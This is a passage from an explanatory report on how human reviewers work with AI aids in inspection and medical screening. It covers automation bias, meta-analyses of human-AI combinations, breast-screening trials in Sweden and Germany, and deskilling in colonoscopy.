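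Teaching people what defects look like is a different kind of training, and it may have more effect on omission errors. Screeners caught many more unflagged bombs when they could recognise the parts of a bomb than when a laptop concealed them. CASRA, which supplies computer-based training, says several studies have shown that such training is essential for good detection. Australia's agriculture department began a trial of CASRA's software in September 2025 to train officers who look for plants and animals in luggage. When CASRA asked about the results a few weeks later, the department had none to report.

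### From the laboratory to the site

The screening experiments were close to the real job. Working screeners judged images from real X-ray machines under a limit of 15 seconds per bag, which many airports also set. The results are good evidence about people who judge images quickly on a screen, such as the Dallas employees who review flagged photographs of homes. They are weaker evidence about a leak crew, which has no 15-second limit and can listen to the pipe before deciding.

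Skitka's students also had gauges that were never wrong, so they could always discover the aid's mistakes. Inspectors rarely have such a reliable check. An ultrasonic echo may come from a crack or from the shape of a weld, and an inspector who is unsure of the source has more reason to go along with the model. Commission errors could therefore be more common on site than in the simulator, and they would be harder to identify afterwards.

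For a long time, researchers had little direct evidence about automated aids in non-destructive testing. In *Assessing and Treating Risks in Mechanised NDT*, Bertovic (2018) wrote that people believed mechanised testing had made inspections more reliable, but that human inspectors still played an important role and the risks were unknown. Her study was a first attempt to explore them. The airport experiments suggest what to look for in a factory or a nuclear plant, but a screener's error rates can't be applied to an analyst who has 90 minutes for one set of data.

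Laboratory participants also have to respond to every case the researchers give them, whereas inspectors in the field can ignore the model's list. Boston's inspectors often passed over restaurants that an algorithm had picked. An organisation that worries only about automation bias may not notice that its inspectors aren't using the model.

The experiments probably understate omission errors in choosing where to inspect, because a screener sees every bag, while a leak crew may visit only the flagged streets.

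In the 2022 experiment, X-ray experts placed the red frames by hand to produce the error rates the researchers wanted, so the results depend on how often the frames were wrong, not on the age or type of software. A newer model could still change the results by making fewer or different mistakes, or by presenting its flags differently. A red frame comes with no explanation, but a language model can add a fluent paragraph about why a patch looks like a crack. Green's review cites evidence that explanations can backfire, so a factory that adds them should test its inspectors again, with some explanations that are convincing but wrong.

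## Does an inspector with a model do better than either alone?

An inspector who misses many of a model's mistakes may still find more defects with the model than without it. At the same time, she may find fewer than the model would if nobody reviewed its flags.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) describes an experiment that shows why the comparison matters. People tried to spot fake hotel reviews and identify birds in photographs, with and without an AI's prediction.

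| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but the AI alone would have scored four points higher than people using it. A company that only compared its staff's accuracy before and after introducing the AI would miss this and call the system a success. With the birds, people and AI together did better than either alone.

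Vaccaro and colleagues call it "human augmentation" when a person with AI does better than the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" when the two together do better than either alone. An organisation that must keep a person in charge needs only the comparison with the person alone. For example, American railroads under the track waiver must have staff verify each defect, so they can't choose to let the system decide. A factory that could let a machine reject tiles without review also needs the comparison with the machine alone, because the reviewers it pays may be making the results worse.

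### What the average experiment found

Vaccaro and colleagues drew 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, they divided each difference in performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average person ahead of about 74 percent of those working unaided. But the combination did, on average, 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

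Whether combining people with AI helped depended heavily on which performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

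In over 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in most inspections. But the results varied widely between experiments, so the average poorly predicts the result at any one factory. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

The second comparison is also biased slightly against the combination. Suppose a person and an AI are both right 80 percent of the time, and an experiment measures each with a standard error of three points. The higher of the two measured scores will average nearly 82 percent by chance. A combination that is also right 80 percent of the time will then seem, on average, almost two points worse than the better of the two.

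A newer analysis by the same researchers reached similar averages from almost entirely different studies. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for experiments on generative AI, read them and extracted the results. Across 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the comparisons that included the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

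Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed that second comparison. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, which they call a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. They also excluded simple predictive models, so a formula like the one Chicago used to rank restaurants would not have qualified. The newer analysis is therefore better evidence about a language model that comments on an image than about a ranked list of streets.

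### What happens as the model improves

A reviewer changes a model's accuracy by correcting some of its mistakes and spoiling some of its right answers. If *a* is the share of cases the model gets right, *c* the share of its mistakes that she corrects, and *d* the share of its right answers that she spoils, then

combined accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *ad*

A reviewer might correct 40 percent of a model's mistakes and spoil 5 percent of its right answers. If the model is right about 800 of 1,000 parts, she corrects 80 mistakes and adds 40, so accuracy rises from 80 to 84 percent. If a better model is right about 950 and her rates stay the same, she corrects only 20 mistakes and adds about 48, so accuracy falls from 95 to about 92 percent.

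A reviewer improves on a model that is right 80% of the time only if the share of its mistakes she corrects is more than four times the share of its right answers she spoils. If the model is right 95% of the time, the first share must be more than 19 times the second. An organisation that tested its reviewers with last year's model therefore can't assume that they still help after an upgrade. They might spoil fewer right answers once they see that the new model is better, but they might also catch a smaller share of its mistakes, because mistakes would be rarer.

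The formula counts all errors equally, but in inspection some errors are usually worse than others. If the 20 corrections are cracks that the model missed and the 48 new mistakes are sound parts that the inspector scraps, her review is still worthwhile as long as a missed crack is at least two and a half times as bad as a scrapped part. A nuclear weapons laboratory can therefore have reason to keep reviewing a model's results long after the model becomes more accurate than its inspectors.

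### How radiologists wasted good advice

Reviewers can fail to benefit from a model even when they pay attention to it and know things it doesn't. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's estimate of the chance of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. Many of the conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues scored the judgements against the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

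The AI, an academic system first described in 2019, was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own about 18 percent closer to them. But on average their judgements became no more accurate, and they took 4 percent longer. Their judgements did become more accurate when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI had never seen.

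The average combined gains in some cases with losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it predicted with high confidence that a patient had no disease, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. The AI also improved the assessments of radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened those of radiologists who had been confident, usually correctly, that there was no disease.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

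An inspector looking at ceramic parts could make both errors. Suppose a part has a 10 percent chance of a crack, and she sees a dark patch that is nine times as common on cracked parts as on sound ones. The chance rises to 50 percent. The software then flags the part, and its flags are also nine times as common on cracked parts. She discounts the flag, treating it as only three times as common, and puts the chance of a crack at 75 percent.

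If the software flagged the part because of the same patch, she learned nothing from the flag and should have stayed at 50 percent, so her answer is too high. If it detected something separate in the acoustic image, she should have gone up to 90 percent, so her answer is too low. Using the flag hurts her in the first case and helps her in the second, and over many parts the two effects could cancel out.

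Double-counting could have made the radiologists worse with the AI's advice than without it, while ignoring part of the advice would not have done so by itself. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's estimate or to the AI alone. This supports the deferral rules described earlier, but the calculation uses the experiment's data, and the study did not test this division of cases in a hospital.

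### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast screening programmes have tested AI on a far larger scale, in routine work. Traditionally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In Sweden's MASAI trial, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

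Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that radiologists using the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44 percent less reading.

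Finding more cancers does not prove that a programme misses fewer dangerous ones, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

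Women in the AI group had 12 percent fewer interval cancers. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that the new arrangement was not worse by more than a set margin. According to the medical reference service epocrates, screening found 80.5 percent of cancers in the group with AI and 73.8 percent in the group without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups.

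These are strong results for the first comparison. The trial did not test the second, because at least one radiologist read each scan and there was no group in which the AI worked alone.

The trial used an older version of the AI, and later improvement has been uneven. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with a later one on old scans. The later version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent, but the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45 percent. An upgrade can therefore mainly improve a model's ability to find what people already find, which helps a team less than the gain in overall accuracy suggests.

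### Breast screening in Germany

In Germany's PRAIM study, radiologists decided whether to use an AI for each scan. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed screenings of about 460,000 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. At least one of the two radiologists used the AI for 260,739 of these women.

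After statistical adjustment, radiologists using the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for more tests with the AI and 38.3 without. Before the adjustment, the AI group had the higher recall rate, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for which radiologists read the scan and for what the AI predicted, and they found almost no leftover difference when they checked the method with a sham treatment. A randomised trial like MASAI is still better evidence.

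PRAIM describes in more detail how radiologists and the model worked together. The model tagged 59 percent of the scans in its group as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious scans. A radiologist first read the scan without help, and if she judged it clear, an alert marked the suspicious area. She could then accept or reject the alert.

Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about one in eight of the cancers found in the AI group, although the second radiologist might have found some of them anyway. The published counts don't show how many women had cancer among those whose alerts the radiologists rejected.

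Radiologists could also overrule a "normal" tag. They sent 8,032 scans tagged normal to consensus meetings, where colleagues decide whether to recall the woman. The meetings led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses, or about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with about six for scans without the tag. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without AI, and recalls 15 percent lower.

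But the 20 cancers may understate what careful readers could have found, because the radiologists could see the tag. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these scans, half as long as on scans with no tag. In the group without AI, where the tag was hidden, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 tagged scans, nearly twice the rate. This difference could be chance, since there were only 45 cancers in total and the two groups weren't strictly comparable. The radiologists who saw the tag also recalled slightly more of these women, so they weren't simply accepting the tag. A factory that rechecks a sample of the parts its model clears should still hide the model's result from the inspectors.

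### Where screening differs from inspection

In both countries, radiologists kept the finding decision. They chose whom to recall, and further tests showed whether those women had cancer. The Swedish AI determined how many people read each scan. This was a mild form of selection decision, since at least one person read every scan.

Leak surveys offer no such guarantee, because crews may never visit an unflagged street. The ScreenTrustMRI trial is a closer parallel. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, the trial invited women whose mammograms looked clear but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9 percent. Researchers then randomly chose who received an MRI. This design can show what extra scans find among flagged women, but not what they would have found among the other 93 percent.

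Screening programmes also learn about their misses, because a missed cancer usually causes symptoms and ends up in a medical record. Some inspectorates could do the same. A water utility could count the mains that burst within two years of a survey and check how many of them the model had not flagged. This count would omit small leaks that never surface, and a similar count for tax fraud would miss many cases, because fraud rarely comes to light on its own.

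Finally, the AI in the Swedish trial partly replaced a second reader, but many inspection teams have only one person on each case. MASAI's results don't support using a model to cut a factory's reviewers from one to none.

### Which remedies help reviewers

PRAIM's safety net showed radiologists the AI's alert only after they had judged the scan, a common proposal for reducing automation bias. The 204 cancers show that a late alert can be useful, but not that it works better than an early one, because no group of radiologists saw the alert first. In Agarwal's study, 35 radiologists judged each patient without the AI and then again with it. The order had no detectable effect on quality, so judging first did not stop the double-counting. The clearest advantage of judging first is that it leaves a record of what the inspector thought alone, which an organisation needs to measure whether the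 model helps her.

A second reviewer seems to help only if the two work independently. Skitka's pairs of students, who shared a simulator and an aid, made as many errors as students working alone. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, an AI acted as a third reader whose results the two radiologists could not see. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to the consensus meeting even when both radiologists had cleared it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional double reading. Nuclear plants use a similar arrangement when software replaces one of the two analysts who review steam generator data.

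In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explaining the AI's output made no significant difference, and neither did showing its confidence. But in the 2026 analysis, AI improved people's performance over working alone by more when it explained its output. This may be because generative AI gives more useful explanations, but the researchers say they can't rule out that the experiments with explanations differed in other ways. They don't report that explanations helped people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone.

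Showing the model's confidence could even do harm, since the radiologists did worse when they saw uncertain AI predictions. A factory could try hiding the score when it falls in the middle range, so that inspectors judge those parts without it.

Some remedies aim to make reviewers think harder. A reminder to verify had no effect on Skitka's students, so a box marked "I have checked this part" probably won't do much either. Having to write a reason takes more thought. The endoscopy researchers whose work on lost skill is described below propose testing "cognitive forcing", which means making people reason before they accept advice. They say behavioural research suggests it might help.

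However, Agarwal and colleagues offered some of the radiologists a $120 bonus that depended on accuracy, and it made no significant difference, so lack of effort was not their main problem. The problem also persisted even though all the radiologists had studied 50 example cases with the AI's output and passed a comprehension test. Practice with immediate feedback had not been enough for the airport screeners either. Longer feedback from real outcomes might teach more, but only if someone eventually finds out whether the inspector was right.

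Planted test cases can provide that answer within a day. They also let an organisation estimate the two rates in the formula above, which are the share of the model's mistakes that a reviewer corrects and the share of its right answers that she wrongly changes. Estimating the first rate to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 90 planted mistakes per reviewer, or over four months at one per working day. A small inspectorate could pool its reviewers' results, but it would not learn which of them need help.

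Dividing the task may help more than any of these. In most experiments, the person and the AI each make the whole decision, and the person then chooses between them. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis gave them separate parts of the work, and the average gain was too uncertain to rely on. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour had better results in both comparisons. This is a correlation across different experiments, but it agrees with Agarwal's calculation that assigning each case to either the person or the AI works better than having both work on it.

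### Do people lose the skill?

All these comparisons assume that people stay as good at working alone as they were before. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that skills fade when a machine takes over the work, and measurements of doctors in Poland may show this happening.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four clinics that introduced an AI in late 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's bowel with a camera. The clinics switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it with examinations done without AI in the three months after.

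Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, having each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The doctors' circumstances changed too. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but not for how busy the doctors were. Detection of larger, more dangerous adenomas did not decline.

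Another figure in the study makes lost skill a less certain explanation. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, still below the 28.4 percent they had found before it was introduced. Their skill may have fallen so far that the AI couldn't make up for it, but a change in patients or workload would also have lowered the rates both with and without the AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, urged caution for similar reasons in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

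A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill after doctors used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

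| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, only the less experienced doctors' improvement while using the AI was statistically significant. The improvement did not clearly last, but neither group became significantly worse than before. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so a modest change could have been missed.

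The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may wear off once the AI is gone. Even a temporary loss would be a problem for a factory whose software fails suddenly, because its inspectors would have to work without it that same day.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Neither study tested these measures. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, the Polish researchers describe their own work as a source of hypotheses and call for trials.

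An industrial laboratory could run a better-controlled test than a clinic can, because it controls what its inspectors look at. Sandia could test operators without highlights on a set of parts with known cracks before they start using the software, and on an equally difficult set a year later. Inspectors who kept working at the microscope would take the same two tests. If only the software users got worse, a change in the parts or the workload could not explain the decline.
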